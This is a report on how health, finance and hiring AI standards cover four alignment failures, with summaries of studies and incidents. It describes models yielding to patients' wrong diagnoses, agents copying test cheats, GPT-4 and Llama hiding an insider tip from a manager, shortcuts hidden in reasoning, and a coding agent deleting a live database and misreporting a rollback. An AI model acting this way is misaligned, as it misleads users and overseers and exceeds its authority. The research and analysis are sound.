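# Which AI failure modes sector standards leave out, and why

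## What are sector AI standards, and what are the four failure modes?

Sector AI standards are documents that set out how organisations in one field, such as health care, banking or hiring, should manage the artificial intelligence (AI) they use. Regulators, accrediting bodies, standards organisations and industry coalitions issue them. A few are law, but many are only advice. They usually cover accuracy, bias, privacy, security and human oversight.

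AI alignment research, a separate field with its own vocabulary, studies misalignment, in which a system acts on objectives that its developers or users did not intend. Sycophancy, specification gaming, deceptive outputs and agentic overreach are four failures it describes that could plausibly occur in a clinic, a bank or a hiring office. Whether sector standards leave these out depends a good deal on what the terms mean and what counts as covering a risk.

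### Four kinds of document

A formal standard comes from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO 14971 sets out how makers of medical devices should manage risk. Such a standard isn't binding on its own, but it gains force when a regulator accepts it as one way of meeting a legal duty or a buyer writes it into a contract. A manufacturer that ignores it then has to show safety another way, or loses the sale.

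Supervisory guidance comes from the agencies that examine firms. The main US example for banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011 and concerns the financial harm that can follow when a bank relies on a quantitative model. The agencies say that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, but they note in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

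Another footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with tools) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own governance practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of both kinds of AI.

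Voluntary frameworks carry no penalty for noncompliance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for "voluntary use" in any sector, and later added a companion profile for generative AI. In health care, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. Hospitals currently face no direct penalty for ignoring this guidance, but the National Law Review expects it to inform future accreditation, which many hospitals rely on to qualify for Medicare payments. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use, described in 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

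A statutory audit rule is legally binding. Under *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not screen candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Candidates who live in New York City must also get at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for thirty days could owe up to $44,000. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits measure only disparate impact (a tool working out worse for one group than for another), and only by race and gender.

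### Sycophancy and automation bias

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, give the example of a financial adviser who asks an AI whether putting one's entire savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move. The sycophantic answer praises the adviser's instinct.

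*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises what the paper terms epistemic integrity, roughly the model's independent judgement. Warmth and sincere agreement are not sycophantic because they do not meet the last condition. A model that drops a sound objection to please the user is sycophantic even if its answer contains no factual error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use a narrower definition, "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth". Under that definition, sycophancy is close to ordinary inaccuracy, so a clause on accuracy more plausibly covers it.

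The familiar category closest to sycophancy is automation bias, people's tendency to defer too much to an automated system. Researchers class it as a form of overreliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions of overreliance agree that it is usually unintentional, results from misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. Sycophancy differs from these human failures because the AI system defers to the user.

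Suppose a doctor suspects migraine, includes that opinion in the prompt and asks for an assessment. The model would have listed a bleed as a possibility from the symptoms alone, but with the doctor's opinion in the prompt, its answer supports migraine. The doctor has not deferred to the model, though the danger grows if they count its agreement as a second opinion. One common remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians form their own view before they consult the tool, but this doesn't address sycophancy unless they also keep that view out of the prompt.

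### Specification gaming and low accuracy

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) credits this standard definition to Krakovna and colleagues. When specification gaming arises in training, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

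Suppose a hospital asks a scheduling agent to cut the average wait on its referral list, and the agent marks the oldest referrals as "patient did not respond" and closes them. The average falls, but nobody sees a doctor sooner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, which includes this example, the measure is flawed, and the hospital would fix the problem by changing what it rewards. In the second, the measure is reasonable but the agent's surroundings contain a loophole. For example, the booking software might restart the clock whenever anyone edits a referral, and the agent might edit every referral each night. The hospital would fix this by repairing the software.

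An auditor can detect low accuracy with a test, but the same test won't reveal specification gaming, because a system that games its specification scores well on it. More testing against the same measure only adds to the evidence in the system's favour.

### Deceptive outputs and hallucination

A deceptive output is a misleading statement made when the system's other behaviour or reasoning indicates that it had the correct information. Hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation, is false content stated with confidence when there is no sign that the system had the correct information. Suppose a rejected candidate asks an employer's assistant whether a person read the application. The assistant has access to a log showing that an automated score decided the outcome, but it replies that a recruiter reviewed the application with care. Without the log, the same reply would have been a hallucination.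 The harm to the candidate is the same in both cases, but giving the assistant better records may prevent only the hallucination, because the deceptive assistant already had the records.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone believe the statement. To find the model's belief, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and discard cases where the answers do not agree. They then ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. "Belief" here means only consistent answers, so the method does not depend on any view about machine minds. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest, which suggests that standards cannot rely on an accuracy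 test to measure honesty as well.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) separates contextual falsehoods, which a reader can establish from the transcript alone, from introspective ones, which require evidence about what the model has learned. The example of the assistant with the log is contextual, as would be many falsehoods in office work, where the correct information is in a file the system has just opened. Even with a transcript, a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer is not enough to show deception under the coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), because the mismatch may be an accident. Openly declining to disclose something does not count as deception either.

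*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses a much broader definition of deception than this report does, one that includes false claims about the world, which are usually classed as hallucination. That definition can be useful for studying effects on the listener. It is a poor fit for comparing standards, because any clause on hallucination would also count as a clause on deception, and the comparison could not show which standards address hallucination but leave out deception.

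### Agentic overreach and security breaches

Agentic overreach means an AI agent taking actions beyond the task or authority it was given. For example, an agent asked by a bank employee to list dormant accounts might also close them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition for software agents. An action is overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. Intentions that the agent never acts on do not count.

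An agent can also overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that looks through a user's bank activity, without being asked, to help budget a trip. This may be useful and hurt no one, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which collects 44 real cases, treats acting outside the assigned scope as in itself a harm to the relationship between the agent and the person who delegates to it.

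Security clauses address a different kind of event. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks, has a security category that covers vulnerabilities someone can exploit to gain unauthorised access or manipulate a system. The bank's agent exploits no vulnerability, because it logs in with valid credentials, on a harmless request, and every entry in the access log looks normal. The two categories overlap when an agent switches off a safeguard to finish its job, but this seems to be the rarer case. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 88 instances of agents bypassing or disabling security controls, against 498 of agents going outside the scope of the task.

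### How training can produce these failures

Developers cannot measure "good advice" directly, so they train a model against a signal they can measure, such as human raters' approval or a test score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model until the second scores its answers highly.

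Training can amplify small leanings in the signal. Suppose that where a user is wrong, raters still pick the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. The predictor learns to score agreement slightly higher. A model trained to get the highest score will then agree nearly always, rather than 55 per cent of the time, unless something restrains it. Developers commonly soften this effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of sycophancy in language models to this kind of training. Users' positive feedback can amplify the habit further after release, as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes.

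*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding a way of behaving that maximises the reward signal in use (*r*<sub>proxy</sub>) while lowering the reward that represents what the developers want (*r*<sub>true</sub>). It cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is immune to this only if one of the two rewards is constant, so no useful proxy is immune. The proof shows that exploits exist, but not that training will find them. Showing that requires measurements like those of Pan and colleagues, who found, as *CheatBench* (2026) summarises, that stronger optimisation can raise the proxy reward while performance on the intended objective gets worse.

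Deception and overreach can both arise from grading that fails to penalize them. If a grader cannot check the claim "I read all forty files", a false report scores as well as a true one. If the score counts finished tasks and ignores side effects, an agent is not penalized for exceeding its instructions. Qu and colleagues observe that the usual tests of coding agents score this way.

Besides training, the framework around a model affects how often it oversteps. The framework is the software that links the model to its tools and determines when it must ask permission. The same authors found that one model overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the framework. Deployers often choose this software, and they also write the prompts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* finds that a prompt is an incomplete version of what the user wants, so an agent can follow it to the letter while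 violating the wishes it leaves out. A hospital can therefore create the conditions for specification gaming without ever training a model.

The four failures overlap because they share an origin. Some researchers classify sycophancy as a form of specification gaming in which approval is the measure being gamed, and a flattering answer is also deceptive if the model had the correct information. One clause in a standard may therefore cover two failures.

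### Four codes for reading a standard

A plain yes or no would hide too much, so the comparison uses four codes. A failure is *named* if the text identifies it, in whatever words. It is *implied* if a broader category or a required control reaches it, meaning that a person who did exactly what the text requires would run into the failure. It is *excluded* if a scope statement puts it outside, as the bank agencies' footnote does with anything peculiar to generative or agentic AI. It is *absent* if nothing in the text reaches it. Consider an invented clause:

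> The hospital shall confirm that a tool's recommendations do not shift towards the opinion of the clinician who asks. The hospital shall compare the tool's risk scores with patients' outcomes every six months. This clause does not cover software that carries out tasks without step-by-step instruction.

| Failure mode | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Named | The opening sentence describes the behaviour without using the word |
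| Specification gaming | Implied | A check against patients' outcomes would expose scores that improve while care does not |
| Agentic overreach | Excluded | The scope statement removes software that acts on its own |
| Deceptive output | Absent | No duty concerns what a tool reports about its own work, such as which records it consulted |

A reader could dispute the entry for specification gaming, because whoever wrote such a clause was probably thinking of models that become outdated, not gaming. The coding is based on what the control would catch, because that is what protects the patient. If the clause had required only "accuracy", specification gaming would have been coded as absent, since a system that games an accuracy test passes it.

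A word search could not have produced this table, because it would have missed sycophancy altogether. Terms are hardly more uniform in the research literature than in the standards. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* reports that one pair of researchers changed their own term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts in 2024. A word search could also return false matches, since documents use the same term for different things, as Slattery and colleagues found. Across 65 classifications of AI risk, they also found that the average document mentioned 8 of 24 types of risk and none mentioned all of them. If documents written to list risks leave out two thirds on average, a gap in a hospital guideline is not by itself a sign of a deliberate omission.

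Naming a risk in a standard also does not ensure that anyone manages it. New York's hiring law names bias, requires an independent audit and sets daily penalties. Yet the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The codes record only what a document asks for. An employer may do less, and a careful hospital may well test for sycophancy even if no document asks it to.

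## Do these failures happen in medical, financial and hiring uses?

Researchers have produced all four failures in controlled tests, several of which used medical or financial tasks. There is much less evidence from working hospitals, banks and employers. Researchers have studied sycophancy in medical advice the most, while the clearest cases of agentic overreach come from software development.

### Sycophancy in medical advice

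Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so an honest reply to someone who asks why one is safer must point out the mistake. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) put requests of this kind to five language models, using 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. The same group had earlier shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied all 50 times, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied 47 times. The larger Llama model refused most often, but only 21 times.

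GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the prompt told them they could refuse and cued them to recall facts about the drugs, refusing for the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. The researchers then trained two of the models further on 300 examples of good refusals. Before this training, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 of 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs. Afterward it refused all of them, but complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests. Chen and colleagues consider that a successful balance, though a clinic might not if its assistant turned down a quarter of reasonable requests.

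All five models are now old, and asking a model to write something false tests obedience as much as agreement. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real consultation. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 cases adapted from US medical licensing questions and case reports. Each model read the patient's account and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted on its own diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. Because the medical evidence stayed the same, the researchers count any move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy.

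The models ended up ranking the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when it was close to the right one. Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, accepted invented diseases in half of the conversations about them. The two commercial models did better, and they matter most for the public because they power the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease and accepted a plausible wrong one in 10.7 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted invented diseases in 2.8 per cent and plausible wrong ones in 15.7 per cent.

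Those rates understate how unstable the diagnoses were. When patients pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations, more often to a third condition than to the one the patient wanted. Whether switching to a third condition counts as sycophancy depends on the definition, because the model gives way to the patient's objection without moving towards the patient's belief, but the patient gets worse advice either way. On the licensing questions, both commercial models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when the patient pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis, which an ordinary exam score would not show.

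The models gave in most often, in 43.0 per cent of conversations, to a simulated patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. Some of those changes could be sensible, because a careful doctor might take that history as a reason to look again. That is harder to argue for another simulated patient, who voiced mild doubt and named no diagnosis. The leading diagnosis still changed in 65.0 per cent of those conversations. The simulated patients also used clinical vocabulary that few real patients have, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have made the models steadier, or might only have helped them rationalise the patient's view.

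Training on medical material seems to reduce the problem without removing it. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3 per cent of the conversations about plausible wrong diagnoses, compared with 79.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Other groups are testing the same weakness. *MedPRESS* (2026) uses five-turn dialogues to record when a model gives in to an unsafe health belief, and *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a systematic gap between the knowledge models show and the answers they maintain under clinical pressure.

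*Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* describes a pilot in Northern California that was closer to real care. AI agents assessed whether doctors had ordered blood cultures appropriately. The agents tended to align with the care team's decisions even when the prompt was neutral, and loaded terms, especially "sepsis", influenced their assessments. They recognised most of the appropriate orders, and agreeing with the care team was correct in those cases. But the agents were meant to check the team's decisions, and a tendency to agree will cause them to miss some mistakes.

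Harm to an actual patient is harder to trace to sycophancy. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist with a type of leukaemia that often progresses slowly, put off treatment because he believed it would worsen a rare complication he thought he had. His oncologist saw no sign of the complication. According to *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, Riley relied on a document from the AI search engine Perplexity. An expert whose research the document cited could not recognise that research in its summary. By the time Riley started treatment, he was too frail to tolerate it well. He died in December 2025.

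Manoranjan and colleagues present this case as sycophancy. The newspaper's account better supports calling it hallucination, because it describes false content but gives little evidence about whether the tools were deferring to Riley's views. Riley's son, who writes a newsletter about AI, did not blame the technology alone. Riley had distrusted doctors for decades and might have refused treatment anyway.

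### Sycophancy in financial analysis

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of influence on eight models answering financial research questions, many of which ask for figures from company filings. In the first, the user disputed the model's answer and asked it to try again. In the second, the model received a made-up profile of the user, with beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer.

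The profile reduced accuracy far more than the user's objections did. On the FinanceBench benchmark, GPT-5.2 kept its accuracy of 87 per cent when the user objected but fell to 49 per cent when it had the profile. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83 to 24 per cent with the profile. Most models also failed to mention that the profile had affected the answer. On a harder benchmark, where models gather the evidence themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the influence in none of their wrong answers when they received the profile through a tool. An analyst reading one of those answers could not tell from it that the client's preferences had affected the figure.

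The general finding seems more reliable than the exact numbers. Seven of the eight models lost accuracy on both benchmarks when they had the profile, but the paper gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the profile, 62 per cent in one table and 45 in another. Zhao and colleagues also call the effect of open disagreement low to modest, although the same model dropped from 87 to 45 per cent under one form of it. All six authors work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.

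Hiring seems to lack a comparable test, although one would be easy to build. A researcher could give a model the same application with and without the recruiter's opinion and see whether the ranking changed.

### Specification gaming of regulations

A regulation, like a training reward, sets measurable conditions that only partly capture what its drafters wanted. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary reward training would therefore lead a model to find loopholes in regulations. They call this behaviour societal hacking.

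The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems in fields that include finance and health care. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation, such as the US securities rule on trading plans for company insiders, and removed the changes authorities had later made to close loopholes. A mid-sized model from the Chinese Qwen family read the old rules and the scoring scheme, then proposed strategies. Another model simulated the consequences and scored them. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

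The model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it produced matched a loophole on the authorities' list. In the simulation of US drug-patent law, its early finds followed the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013. Raising the penalties in the scoring scheme delayed the first exploit but had little effect on the total. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own finds, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative.

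It is less clear how much the training contributed. Without this training, the same model recovered 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled many answers from it. It had probably read about some of these loopholes in its original training text, so it may have recalled some of them rather than worked them out. The other 40 rule systems are invented, which helps to control for this. In the 20 with realistic settings, the trained model found 51.95 per cent of the planted loopholes and plain sampling found 44.15 per cent. In the 20 set in fictional worlds, sampling did better, finding 60.60 per cent compared with the trained model's 52.10 per cent.

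The study is therefore good evidence that a model will propose strategies that obey a rule but defeat its purpose when the score rewards them. It is weaker evidence that reward training causes this behaviour. Liu and colleagues found similar results in four other downloadable models but did not train any closed frontier model. They present the work as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. The nearest equivalent at a bank would be an assistant that is scored on costs saved and proposes plans that pass the compliance check but still do what the rule was meant to prevent.

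### Résumé screeners that favour their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examined hiring in which applicants and employers use the same AI. The researchers had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common, then used the same models as screeners. Most models favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the paper's measure, this self-preference ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

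Xu and colleagues describe the screener's preference for its own prose as a bias. It is not specification gaming, because the screener gains no score by choosing that prose. But the bias creates a flawed measure that another system could game. If a company trained a résumé-writing model on the screener's rankings, that model could learn to produce the preferred style without making anyone a better candidate, which would be specification gaming. The experiment did not test this. It used models such as GPT-4o, which are no longer current, and two simple remedies cut the preference for AI-written résumés over human ones by between 17 and 63 per cent.

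### How cheating spreads between agents

Tests of specification gaming usually examine one model working alone, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined teams. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy that test, so an honest agent had to report the fault or accept a failed test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that held up fairly well against insistent patients.

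Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A single sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and no such sentence.

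Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often a team of billing or loan-processing agents would start cheating on its own. But they give a bank or hospital reason to doubt a test that examines each agent separately.

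### Deceptive outputs in trading and medicine

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on deception in finance, in which Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market in 2023. The model received an insider tip and traded on it. It then left the tip out when it reported the trade to its fictional manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie.

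*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that the experimenters supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the tempting tip, so GPT-4 may only have continued a story about a dishonest trader. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4 formed its own deceptive aim, but it matters less to a bank, because a false reason for a trade misleads the compliance officer who reads it, regardless of why the model gave it.

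The paper's experiment measured deception only in runs where the model had already traded on the tip, and the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often it did so. If a model trades on the tip in 20 of 100 runs and hides it in 16 of those, its deception rate by this method is 80 per cent, although it deceived its manager in only 16 per cent of all runs.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) shows the same behaviour in more detail, with a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model's private reasoning included a plan to leave out the tip to keep "plausible deniability", and its report credited the trade to further market analysis. When the manager asked whether it had any advance information, its reply attributed the profit to luck. This is a very clear case of deceptive output, because the reasoning contains the truth and the report contradicts it.

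The evidence in finance is less direct for newer models. Zhao and colleagues measured unacknowledged influence in models from 2025. This would mislead a reader, but the test does not show that the models had registered the influence, so their failure to report it does not meet the definition. The MASK benchmark did separate lying from error, but its questions were general, not specific to finance.

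In medicine, the drug-name experiment is an example of this failure as well as of sycophancy. The models could match acetaminophen to Tylenol but still explained why one was better than the other. There seems to be no similar test for hiring, such as one that checks whether an assistant misreports how it handled an application.

People often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is being honest. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Vaid cites a similar result from an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which agents under strong training pressure kept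 cheating but hid the intent in their reasoning.

Failing to mention a shortcut is not quite a false statement, so this too is a borderline case under the definition. It still makes a model's reasoning weaker evidence for an audit, because a hospital or bank that finds no sign of a shortcut there cannot conclude that the model took none, particularly if it doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

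### Agentic overreach in software work

The clearest documented incidents of overreach come from software development, and no incident in a hospital, bank or hiring office has been documented in comparable detail. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

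The deletion was clearly overreach, since the agent had access to the database but no permission to alter it. The false statement about the rollback is harder to classify, because public accounts don't make clear whether the agent had information that a rollback was possible.

The counts and tests of coding agents described earlier show that such incidents are not isolated. They are probably concentrated in software partly because people use AI most there. Vaid cites a finding that 37.2 per cent of conversations with one widely used assistant concerned computer and mathematical occupations. Programmers also keep detailed logs and discuss failures in public, whereas a bank has good reasons not to disclose that an agent closed the wrong accounts. The lack of reports from medicine, finance and hiring is therefore weak evidence that overreach is rare in those sectors.

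### Strength of the evidence by sector

In the table below, "strong" means several independent tests in the sector, including tests of current models. "Moderate" means at least one direct test in the sector, and "weak" means evidence from a related behaviour or a distant simulation. "None" means the evidence comes only from other fields.

| Failure mode | Health care | Finance | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
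| Sycophancy | Strong in simulated consultations, with one pilot in real records | Moderate: one study, by an AI vendor | None |
| Specification gaming | Weak: simulated drug-patent rules, far from patient care | Moderate: simulated securities rules | Weak: a screening bias that another system could game |
| Deceptive output | Moderate: drug-name requests to older models | Moderate: simulated insider trading by older models | None |
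| Agentic overreach | None | None | None |

None of these ratings is based on a confirmed case of harm in a working hospital, bank or employer. This matters because some drafters of standards, including NIST, list only risks supported by empirical evidence. Laboratory results could now be enough to meet that requirement for sycophancy in health care, but much of that work is very recent. The drug-name study by Chen and colleagues appeared in October 2025, a month after the Joint Commission and CHAI released their guidance for hospitals.

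## Which risks do health AI standards name?

Health AI standards most often name error, bias, loss of privacy, weak security, overreliance and declining performance as risks. The main guidance for US hospitals does not name specification gaming, agentic overreach, sycophancy or deceptive output. More specialised documents from 2026 name the first two but not the others.

### Risk management for medical devices

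Much of this vocabulary comes from medical device safety. ISO 14971, the risk standard for device makers, starts with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. For each hazard, the manufacturer works out which events could expose a person to it and what injury might follow, then judges the risk by how likely and severe that injury is. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings. The standard is voluntary, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recognises it.

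In the earlier example, a model leaves out a possible bleed because the doctor's prompt mentions migraine. A manufacturer using ISO 14971 would probably list a wrong assessment as the hazard and an untreated bleed as the harm, then look for causes. If its engineers think of poor training data but not of sycophancy, they will add more cases of bleeding to the training data and test the model again. It will pass, because no test prompt includes a doctor's opinion. The standard allows engineers to list sycophancy as a cause, but nothing in it directs them to consider it.

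AAMI/BS 34971, a companion guide from 2023, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning and gives examples of hazards. They include poor data, bias, users who trust the system too much (automation bias), and systems that keep learning after release. The guide does not cover the opposite problem to automation bias, in which the system defers to its users.

Newer work on AI security takes the same approach. The *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry council that works on cybersecurity, describes security assessments for AI as "complementing, not replacing" ISO 14971. HSCC's implementation guide also requires a failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a system could go wrong and traces the effects of each. Because this analysis starts from the system's behaviour, the team is more likely to list sycophancy or overreach, but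 only if someone on the team has heard of them.

### What the FDA reviews

The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, asks manufacturers to manage risk. Its main concerns include performance in different groups of patients, bias, security, and drift, which is a loss of accuracy as patients or data change.

A lot of health software never reaches this review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device:

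- administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools
- software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle
- some software that advises clinicians, provided it does not analyse medical images and the clinician can check the basis for its advice

In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its enforcement for some tools that give clinicians a single recommendation. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside review too, because their developers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. Nobody has to do a device risk analysis for these products, even though millions of people ask them about symptoms.

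The FDA has also chosen to focus enforcement on automated tools that work without a physician, according to Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen's *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA. They estimate that covering all health AI would take a much larger budget. The FDA's choice makes sense for errors that a doctor can spot, but it works less well for sycophancy, because a doctor is unlikely to question an answer that agrees with their own opinion.

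Mental health chatbots have brought sycophancy into the debate about medical device rules. In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed generative AI devices for mental health. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, responded to a request for public comment on AI-enabled medical devices. It called for chatbot design that prevents sycophancy, benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise, and a trusted third party to evaluate the chatbots. Public comments have no legal force.

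International and academic lists are closer to the older vocabulary. The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, first published in January 2024, warns of false, biased or incomplete statements and of automation bias. It is advice to governments, developers and health providers. The National Academies' *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* lists privacy and security, bias, output limitations, brittleness and hallucinations as the primary risks.

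### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

Hospitals still have to manage the software that the FDA does not review. Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI has seven elements and covers much of this software, including tools for scheduling, clinical notes, billing codes and insurance approvals.

| Element | Main risks named |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy and governance | Adverse events that the hospital's board does not hear about |
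| 2. Privacy and transparency | Unauthorised use or release of patient data; patients unaware that AI affects their care |
| 3. Data security and use | Theft, unauthorised access, and identifying patients from anonymised data |
| 4. Quality monitoring | Changes in performance as data or software change; bias |
| 5. Safety reporting | Unsafe recommendations, a major loss of performance after an update, biased outputs |
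| 6. Risk and bias assessment | Poor results for patients unlike those in the training data; misdiagnosis |
| 7. Education and training | Improper use; errors and biases that staff fail to notice |

The introduction also names opaque "black box" decisions, disrupted workflows and overreliance that weakens human judgement. The guidance never mentions hallucination, even though it covers generative tools.

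Element 4 comes closest to covering the four failures. It tells hospitals to compare a tool's outputs with known parameters and to assess outcomes relevant to its use. Suppose a hospital did this for the scheduling agent described earlier, which shortened the average wait by closing old referrals. The hospital would find the problem if it counted how many patients saw a doctor, but it would record an improvement if it measured the average wait. The guidance therefore covers specification gaming only if the hospital chooses the right outcome.

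It does not cover the other three failure modes. Comparing outputs with known answers won't reveal sycophancy unless the test includes a clinician's opinion. The access controls in element 3 determine who can open patient data, but an agent that oversteps usually already has valid access. The transparency duties cover what a hospital tells its staff and patients about AI, not whether a tool reports its own work truthfully.

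The Joint Commission and CHAI state that they do not intend to direct the development of AI tools. That does not rule out addressing failures that arise in training, because a hospital can observe all four in use. The hospital is also supposed to ask vendors how they tested a tool and evaluated its biases, and it could easily add a question about sycophancy.

Palmieri and colleagues also criticise the guidance for leaving hard decisions to each hospital, which should notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Cost is another problem. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital may lack the expertise to run its own bias audit and rely on the vendor's assurances. Among hospitals that use AI, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on local data and only 44 per cent had checked for bias, so many do not test even for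 the risks that the guidance names.

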